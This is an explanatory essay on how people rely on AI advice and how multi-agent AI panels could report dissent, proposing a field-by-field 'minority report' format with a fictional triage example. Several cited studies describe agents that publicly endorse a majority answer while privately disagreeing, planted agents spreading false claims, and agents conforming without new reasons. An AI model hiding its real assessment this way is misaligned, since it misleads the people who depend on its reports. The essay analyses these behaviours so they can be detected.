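Some earlier experiments started with advice from one AI and added a second view. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another person's judgement. When that person usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points, but underreliance rose by about 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller harm outweighed the larger benefit:

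0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, so a difference this small could easily be chance. On these figures, the second opinion would help only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time.

People lost trust in the AI when the second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. We can estimate how far they should have done so. The people who usually agreed with the AI did so on 82% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong. If one of them disagreed, the chance that the AI was right fell from 75% to

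(0.75 × 0.18) / (0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 57%.

The disagreement was therefore a warning and a good reason to reread the review, but the AI was still more likely to be right than wrong. A participant who rejected the AI's answer at every disagreement would have lost accuracy.

In the film review experiment, an agreeing second opinion did not increase trust in the AI, although it did in the car experiment. Participants may have needed less reassurance because most people can judge a film review more easily than the price of a car. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

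In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The stated source made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four versions they tried.

A third experiment, with 336 people, showed second opinions only to participants who asked for them. Fewer than 40% ever did. Across everyone who had the option, underreliance still rose, while the fall in overreliance was not significant. A later analysis found a more encouraging result among 31 people who asked at least once and received opinions that usually agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without that option, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. When second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, people who asked for them also became more likely to reject right answers.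 The analysis matched people by age, education and similar traits, but those who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful in ways that such matching cannot capture.

The second opinions in these experiments came without reasons. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, had already tested whether reasons help. They asked 178 people which of 20 hotel reviews were fake. One group saw an AI's prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted in the review. Another group also saw a second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words highlighted. The second group accepted significantly fewer of the first AI's wrong predictions, but the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

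A third group saw words for and against the prediction, all from the first model. This group relied on the model's wrong predictions more than the group that saw a second model disagree, so extra information alone does not explain the effect of the disagreement.

Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had simply become more sceptical. But the AI was right on 12 reviews and wrong on eight, so accuracy would stay the same if underreliance rose by about two percentage points for every three-point fall in overreliance. Participants also reported trusting the AI less when they saw the dissent. Most of the effect therefore looks like a general loss of trust, though the study could have missed a modest improvement in people's ability to tell when the AI was right.

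The researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so the AI was right 60% of the time instead of its usual 87%. Doubting an adviser does less harm when it is wrong this often. The highlighted words were also hard to check, because even if a word might be typical of fake reviews, participants had no way to confirm that the particular review was fake.

### Quiz teams that learned whom to trust

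People improved most clearly at telling good advice from bad when they worked with the same AIs repeatedly and saw how they performed. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and chose their AI teammates from a pool of 16. Over 24 matches, the researchers recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to use an AI's answer.

For each of these questions, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and chose a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly above the 77.6% they would have scored by always choosing a correct AI answer when there was one.

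Teams still found disagreement difficult. They switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. Teams did worse when one AI supported their own wrong answer, failing to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% during the tournament. Players could see which AIs answered well, and used this when choosing teammates for later rounds. The rounds had different themes, so some of the improvement may come from the questions. The sample was also small, with nine teams.

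The AIs' confidence scores helped players little. Decisions based on them were right 52.3% of the time. The AIs were built differently, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

Evidence was more useful. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one case, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence and cited the question's text. A player said they trusted the citation more, and the team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

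Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or shared many words with the question, but the best signs of a right answer were that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently. Only one feature, how well an explanation was grounded in evidence, ranked highly both for predicting right answers and for winning players' trust. A quotation could therefore persuade people even if it didn't support the answer.

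Gor and colleagues did not randomly assign explanations to teams. An AI that cites clues well may also have answered easier questions, so the study can't prove that the citations caused the better decisions.

### Which cases to check, and which side to believe

People can use a split to decide which cases to look at more closely, even if they cannot tell which side is right. This works only if the panel is wrong more often when divided, as in the earlier calculation for the insurer's five agents. Mishra and colleagues deliberately removed this link between agreement and accuracy, so their display could not help participants decide which cars to examine. Most real systems probably fall between these two examples, and a developer would have to measure how much a split raises the chance of error in each system.

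Users also need to know the result. Without it, they seem to treat agreement as reassuring and disagreement as suspicious, as a rough rule. The car buyers were reassured by agreement when they should not have been. The readers of film reviews were too suspicious of the AI when the second opinion disagreed with it, since the AI was often still right.

Choosing between two answers in the same case is harder. A bare vote, an unexplained second opinion or highlighted words mostly changed how much people trusted the AI. The quiz players chose better when they had some experience of each AI's strengths, and they seem to have benefited from evidence they could compare with the question. For the claims manager, the equivalents would be each agent's record on similar claims and the line about corrosion in the plumber's report.

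No experiment described here randomly varied whether a dissent came with a source that people could check. A company with an AI panel could run such an experiment by giving some users only the dissenting agent's conclusion and others the same conclusion with a link to the evidence. For each group, it would need to count separately how often users followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. If it measured only accuracy or satisfaction, it could mistake greater trust for better judgement, or choose a vague summary because users dislike conflict.

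## What the cases share, and what an AI minority report would contain

A company that wants its AI panel to report disagreement can borrow from institutions that have long done so. The table compares nine of these institutions with three AI systems.

| | Who writes the dissent? | Signed and published? | Gives reasons? | Reaches the text the decision-maker reads? | Must anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
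| US Supreme Court | The dissenting justice | Yes | Usually | Yes, alongside the judgment | No |
| EU Court of Justice | Nobody | No | No | No | No |
| IPCC | The chapter's authors | Published, unsigned | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| US intelligence estimates | The dissenting agency | Signed, usually secret | Yes | In shortened form | No |
| SAGE | Nobody | No | No | No | No |
| FDA panels | Each member, aloud | Yes | Yes | The vote does, but the reasons are in a transcript | No |
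| European Medicines Agency | The dissenting members | Yes | Yes | In an appendix | No |
| NASA | The dissenter, together with the other side | Signed, internal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US nuclear regulator | The dissenting employee | Signed, public only if management agrees | Yes | In an attachment | Yes |
| Microsoft's Model Council | Each model writes a full report | Shown to the user | Yes | Through a judge model's cover letter | No |
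| Perplexity's Model Council | The synthesizer | Shown to the user | Depends on the synthesizer | Unless the synthesizer resolves it first | No |
| Meta Council | The agents list objections and the synthesizer combines them | Shown to the user, with the agent's name | Yes | In its own section | No |

Dissenters who write their own objections usually get their reasons onto the record. When someone else writes them, the minority view can be weakened or, as in SAGE's minutes, left out. The IPCC's 2021 figure for extreme sea-level rise is an exception, because the whole author team agreed on the text and engineers still got a number they could plan around.

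Reasons also tend to get lost when a full document is condensed for a busy reader. The dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes shrank from several pages to one sentence. NASA largely avoids this because the dissenter presents the dispute directly to the manager who will decide.

Only NASA and the nuclear regulator require a reply, although Supreme Court justices often give one anyway.

A missing dissent doesn't prove agreement in any of these institutions. German judges have voted against a ruling without writing a dissent, and NASA engineers can disagree with a decision without recording their disagreement.

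None of the institutions appears to publish a running record of how often its dissenters turn out to be right. This is understandable for courts, since nobody can look up the correct answer to a constitutional question. It is harder to justify for drug regulators and intelligence agencies, because later evidence settles many of their disputes.

### Where the analogy with human dissent fails

Writing a dissent takes a judge time and effort, so a judge who writes one probably cares about the point. But a language model can write a dissent for either side in seconds. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), each model tested produced 300 arguments about 15 legal disputes, half for each party.

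According to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people who have to play devil's advocate often argue weakly for views they don't hold. A listener can therefore take a half-hearted objection as a sign that the speaker may not believe it, but a model may object just as fluently when it is only following an instruction.

An agent's signature also means less, because the agent has no reputation to lose. Developers can make this worse by giving agents impressive job titles. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an automated auditor to examine medical panels whose agents played specialists. The auditor found that the authority of a role had distorted the panel's reasoning in 29% of the cases. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of how models revise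 their decisions when a source disagrees, recommends weighing the disagreement by the evidence rather than the source's label. It leaves open whether a proven track record should count for more.

Agents are also less independent than people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated voters, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. When a dissenting agent runs on the same model as the majority, its dissent may be only chance variation in the model's output.

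Finally, some human dissents have purposes that an agent's lacks. A justice may hope to persuade a later court, but an agent's dissent disappears when the session ends unless a program saves it. People who lose a vote may also need to feel that the process was fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 181 people who all saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Those who could explore the experiences behind other participants' views found the decisions more legitimate. An outvoted agent doesn't need this reassurance, although a patient or customer affected by the panel's decision might.

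### What agents make possible

These differences weaken the analogy, but agents have compensating advantages. A developer can rerun them, question them and score their past dissents.

Suppose one of five agents objects to paying an insurance claim. The developer can run the panel another 20 times with fresh agents. If the objection appears in only one of those runs, it was probably a fluke. If it appears in 15, the original 4–1 vote understated the disagreement. A court can't repeat a case this way because its justices would remember their earlier votes.

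Questioning an answer is useful even when there is no dissent. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) put medical exam questions to eight samples of one small model. All eight agreed at first on 746 questions, and on 100 of these (13.4%) they were all wrong. The researchers then had the model search for evidence against its answer, showed the eight samples what it found and asked them to answer again. Across the tests, wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3–5.5%. On those figures, if an answer changed, the chance that the original was wrong would rise from 13% to between 28% and 55%.

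A test like this could have helped the analysts who agreed about Iraq's chemical weapons, but it would not have been a complete safeguard, since most of the model's wrong answers survived the challenge.

Scoring agents requires cases whose correct answers eventually become known. An insurer could check which agents were right about past leaks once a builder opened the wall. The score could become outdated when the company changed its models, and rerunning agents can't reveal a mistake they make every time. Even so, a company that kept such a score would know more about its dissenters than any of the nine institutions seems to know about theirs.

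### The report, field by field

A minority report for an AI panel should begin with the exact question the agents answered, because the aducanumab panel's vote was easy to misapply after the FDA changed the question. Eight fields follow.

| Field | What it contains | Case it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Each agent's answer before it saw any others, and the model it runs on | IPCC guidance that authors write down their own views before discussion |
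| Final vote | The number of agents on each side, and which ones | The FDA's public votes |
| Who changed, and why | Every switch and the reason given | Supreme Court justices whose switches the published vote conceals |
| Premise in dispute | The narrowest question on which the two sides differ | NASA's joint statement of facts |
| Minority's case | The dissenters' own reasons, with sources | Divergent positions at the European Medicines Agency |
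| Majority's reply | A direct response to the minority's main point | The written decisions of the US nuclear regulator |
| Past record | How often the minority was right in similar splits | The Supreme Court, where people remember Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* and forget most others |
| What would settle it | A test, document or question, and its cost | The dispute over Mysimba's long-term effects on the heart |

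The program that runs the panel can fill in the first two fields automatically. The third is harder because an agent can publicly agree with the majority while giving a different answer in private. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) detect this by privately asking each agent for its answer after every round. The private answer can be worse than the public one. In their experiment, planted agents spread a false claim, and the other agents accepted it in private more often than they endorsed it in public.

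Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use private answers to predict when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. Their model has three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
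- *γ* is the rate at which agents who meet disagreement switch from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they switch from right to wrong.

A small correct minority grows only if

*c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

If *γ* were 0.2 and *a* were 0.3, for example, discussion could help the group only if agents hid their disagreement less than 40% of the time. In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly made it help more. A panel's log should therefore include both answers, because a 5–0 final vote means little if the two often differ.

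Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, found that asking a model what a disagreement will be about doesn't work as a way to find the premise in dispute. They define a crux as a question on which a model's separate attempts at a problem disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They had models forecast 59 basketball games nine times each, then compared every pair of forecasts. Even when a model had read the same scouting reports as the forecasters, the cruxes it predicted matched the real ones less often than if the researchers had shuffled the two lists at random.

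A single forecast also left out many cruxes. Five of the nine forecasts contained 61% of the cruxes that the full set contained. A synthesizer with five agents should therefore compare all ten pairs, including pairs that gave the same answer, because agents can agree on a conclusion for conflicting reasons. It can't list every crux, since nine forecasts of one game produced about 28 distinct ones. It should choose a question that separates the minority from the majority, then ask each agent whether a different answer to that question would change its vote.

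The dissenting agent should state the minority's case itself rather than have its views summarized. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, recommend linking every AI summary to the exact quotations behind it, which would let a reader check each claim. The report should also label any objection that an agent made on instruction. By contrast, the system Lee and colleagues built for human groups invents an objection if nobody sends it one, so the group can't tell whether anyone actually disagrees.

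A developer could adapt the method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) to produce the majority's reply. The method makes each of two disagreeing models identify the conflict and credit the stronger argument before refining its own. The dissenter should also confirm that the reply states its point fairly, a check that a stricter duty to answer would also require of a manager. Models may concede too easily, which is another reason to save their first answers.

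The past record should cover splits on similar questions and show how often the outvoted agents were right, not just whether any agent had the right answer. A right answer from one of the agents is useful only if the reader has some way to recognise it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

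The last field lists what the reader should check. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system for medical questions that automates part of this checking. When the available evidence can't resolve a conflict, the system writes a new search query about the specific gap, and it limits the number of these searches. Sometimes the dissent is a request for information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested three models on 200 clinical situations, many with incomplete evidence. In 45 of them, Qwen's output was a request for more information, while Gemini and GPT treated the evidence as sufficient to decide. A report that counted those requests as votes against the other two models would misstate Qwen's position.

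### A triage decision by five agents

Here is the format applied to a fictional case. A nurse on a telephone health line uses a panel of five agents. The caller is 58 and has diabetes. For three hours she has felt sick, sweaty and unusually tired, with an ache between her shoulder blades but no chest pain. She thinks it is indigestion. The nurse asks the panel, "Does this caller need emergency care tonight, or can she see her own doctor tomorrow?"

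| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First answers | Doctor tomorrow: A, B and C, which all run on model X. Emergency tonight: D (model Y) and E (model Z). |
| Final vote | Doctor tomorrow, 4–1. E dissents. |
| Who changed, and why | D changed after one round. It mentioned the other agents' agreement but no new fact. |
| Premise in dispute | Does the lack of chest pain make a heart attack unlikely in this caller? |
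| Minority's case | "Diabetes can dull the pain of a heart attack. Sweating, nausea and back pain began together." Sources: call notes, lines 4 and 7; medical record. |
| Majority's reply | "We accept that diabetes can hide chest pain. But the symptoms began after a heavy meal and eased when she took an antacid." E agrees that this states its point fairly. |
| Past record | In 60 similar splits, the lone agent that wanted emergency care was right 9 times (15%). |
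| What would settle it | A heart tracing and a blood test, both available at the hospital tonight. |

A synthesizer might have written, "The panel advises an appointment with her doctor tomorrow." The full report makes that advice look much weaker because it shows that three of the four votes for waiting came from copies of one model, and the fourth came from an agent that gave in without a new reason.

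The nurse can send the caller to hospital without believing that E is right. Judging by the record, there is a 15% chance that the caller needs emergency care, although with only 60 past cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. The majority may well be right that she has indigestion, but a 15% chance is more than enough to send her, because a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary trip.

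*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a similar dispute in a real test of AI agents. Three specialist agents had to decide whether a patient had mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two rejected the diagnosis because the patient had no fever and scans showed no abscess. The third accepted it because of redness and swelling. A fourth agent, acting as the senior doctor, sided with the minority because the missing signs would appear only at a later stage. In both cases the majority relied on the absence of a symptom, while the minority relied on symptoms that were present. Stating the disputed premise makes that difference easy to see. The researchers chose the mastitis case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such minorities are right.

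### When checking a split pays

Checking takes time, and it can lead someone to abandon a correct answer. For the average split,

gain = *p*·*d*·*L* − *m*·*f*·*L* − *c*.

The terms are:

- *p* is the chance that the minority is right, and *m* the chance that the majority is.
- *d* is the chance that a check makes the decision-maker switch to the minority's answer when the minority is right.
- *f* is the chance that a check makes them switch when the majority is right.
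- *L* is the cost of a wrong decision, and *c* the cost of the check.

The first product is the expected saving from errors that the check corrects, and the second is the expected loss from errors that it introduces. For *p*, we can use the 25.5% that He and colleagues measured. The other values are illustrative. Suppose *m* is 0.7, which leaves a 4.5% chance that both sides are wrong. A check leads to the right switch half the time (*d* = 0.5) and to a wrong one 10% of the time (*f* = 0.1). An error costs 40 hours of work and a check costs two. The gain is then

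0.255 × 0.5 × 40 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 5.1 − 2.8 − 2 = 0.3 hours.

If *f* is 0.2, the second term doubles and the result is a loss of 2.5 hours. The break-even *f* is about 0.11, so a small change in how often people are misled can determine whether checking is worthwhile.

The type of question matters just as much. The next table keeps *d*, *L* and *c* the same. The second and third values of *p* are the highest and lowest rates that He and colleagues found on their six tests.

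| Type of question | *p* | *m* | *f* | Gain per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests | 0.255 | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.3 hours |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +5.4 hours |
| What a pronoun refers to | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.4 hours |

Even a check that uses no resources does more good than harm only if *d* / *f* is greater than *m* / *p*. He and colleagues compared two automatic methods on data in which the majority was right about 2.9 times as often as the minority, so *d* had to be more than 2.9 times *f*. For GPT-4o as a judge, *d* was 0.40 and *f* was 0.18, a ratio of 2.2, which is too low. For the trained classifier, *d* was 0.22 and *f* was 0.018, a ratio of about 13, which is high enough.

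If an error cost 40 hours, the classifier would save about 1.7 hours per split before its running costs, and GPT-4o would lose 1.4.

Nobody seems to have measured *d* and *f* for people who read a minority report with evidence they can check. In the experiments with split advice, participants often became more sceptical of both right and wrong advice, which suggests that *f* could be high if the report states a dissent without evidence.

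The formula also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is clearly false for the nurse. Suppose leaving a wrong majority in place costs 40 hours, but wrongly abandoning a right one costs only four. Even with *f* at 0.2, the gain becomes

5.1 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 4 − 2 = 2.5 hours.

A dissent that warns of serious and irreversible harm can justify a check even if the minority is usually wrong, but the minority needs a better track record to justify a drastic step.

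### Showing dissents without tiring the reader

If the agents disagreed as often as He and colleagues' agents did, a nurse who takes 60 calls in a shift would see about 23 splits. Reading a two-minute report on each would take about 45 minutes, and the nurse would probably soon start skipping them.

Adding agents makes this worse. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how often independent advisers split with at least two on each side. If each adviser is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 8% for a panel of five and 61% for 20, even though the majority of the larger panel is right more than 99.999% of the time. Correlated errors would usually make splits rarer, but they would also make the majority less reliable. Either way, a company that shows every split will interrupt its staff more often as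 the panel grows, even when nothing is wrong.

The program should save every report but show the reader only those that are likely to be worth checking. If the company has too few past cases to estimate this, it could use signs of uncertainty in the debate. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words during the debate, which requires no extra calls to the models. Given one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one scored as more uncertain about 74% of the time, compared with 63–65% for the best earlier methods. That is accurate enough to help choose which disagreements to show, but not to decide which answer is right.

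When the report does appear, the reader should first see one line, such as "4–1 for waiting. Diabetes may be hiding chest pain. A heart tracing would settle it." The full report can be a click away. Such a line includes the point that can be checked, which the president's one-page summary on Iraq left out.

Wang and Kuang cite controlled experiments in which AI suggestions encouraged confirmation bias when they arrived before people had done their own analysis, but helped people check their work when they came afterwards. The nurse could therefore record a provisional decision before opening the report. This takes a few seconds and also lets the company measure how often the dissent changes a decision.

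A duty to answer should be rarer still, because staff who have to reply to every dissent will start pasting in stock phrases. The company could require a reply when an error would be serious or hard to reverse and the dissent cites evidence that the reader can check. One sentence about the disputed premise would be enough. The nurse need not write a reply if she sends the caller for a heart tracing, because the test will check the dissent's concern, but she should record her reason in the log if she tells the caller to wait.

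The company also needs to check some cases that its rule doesn't select. If it investigates only the splits it shows, it will never learn how often the hidden dissents were right, and its past record will become misleading. It could investigate a small random sample of the hidden splits and unanimous answers, then adjust the rule when the results change.
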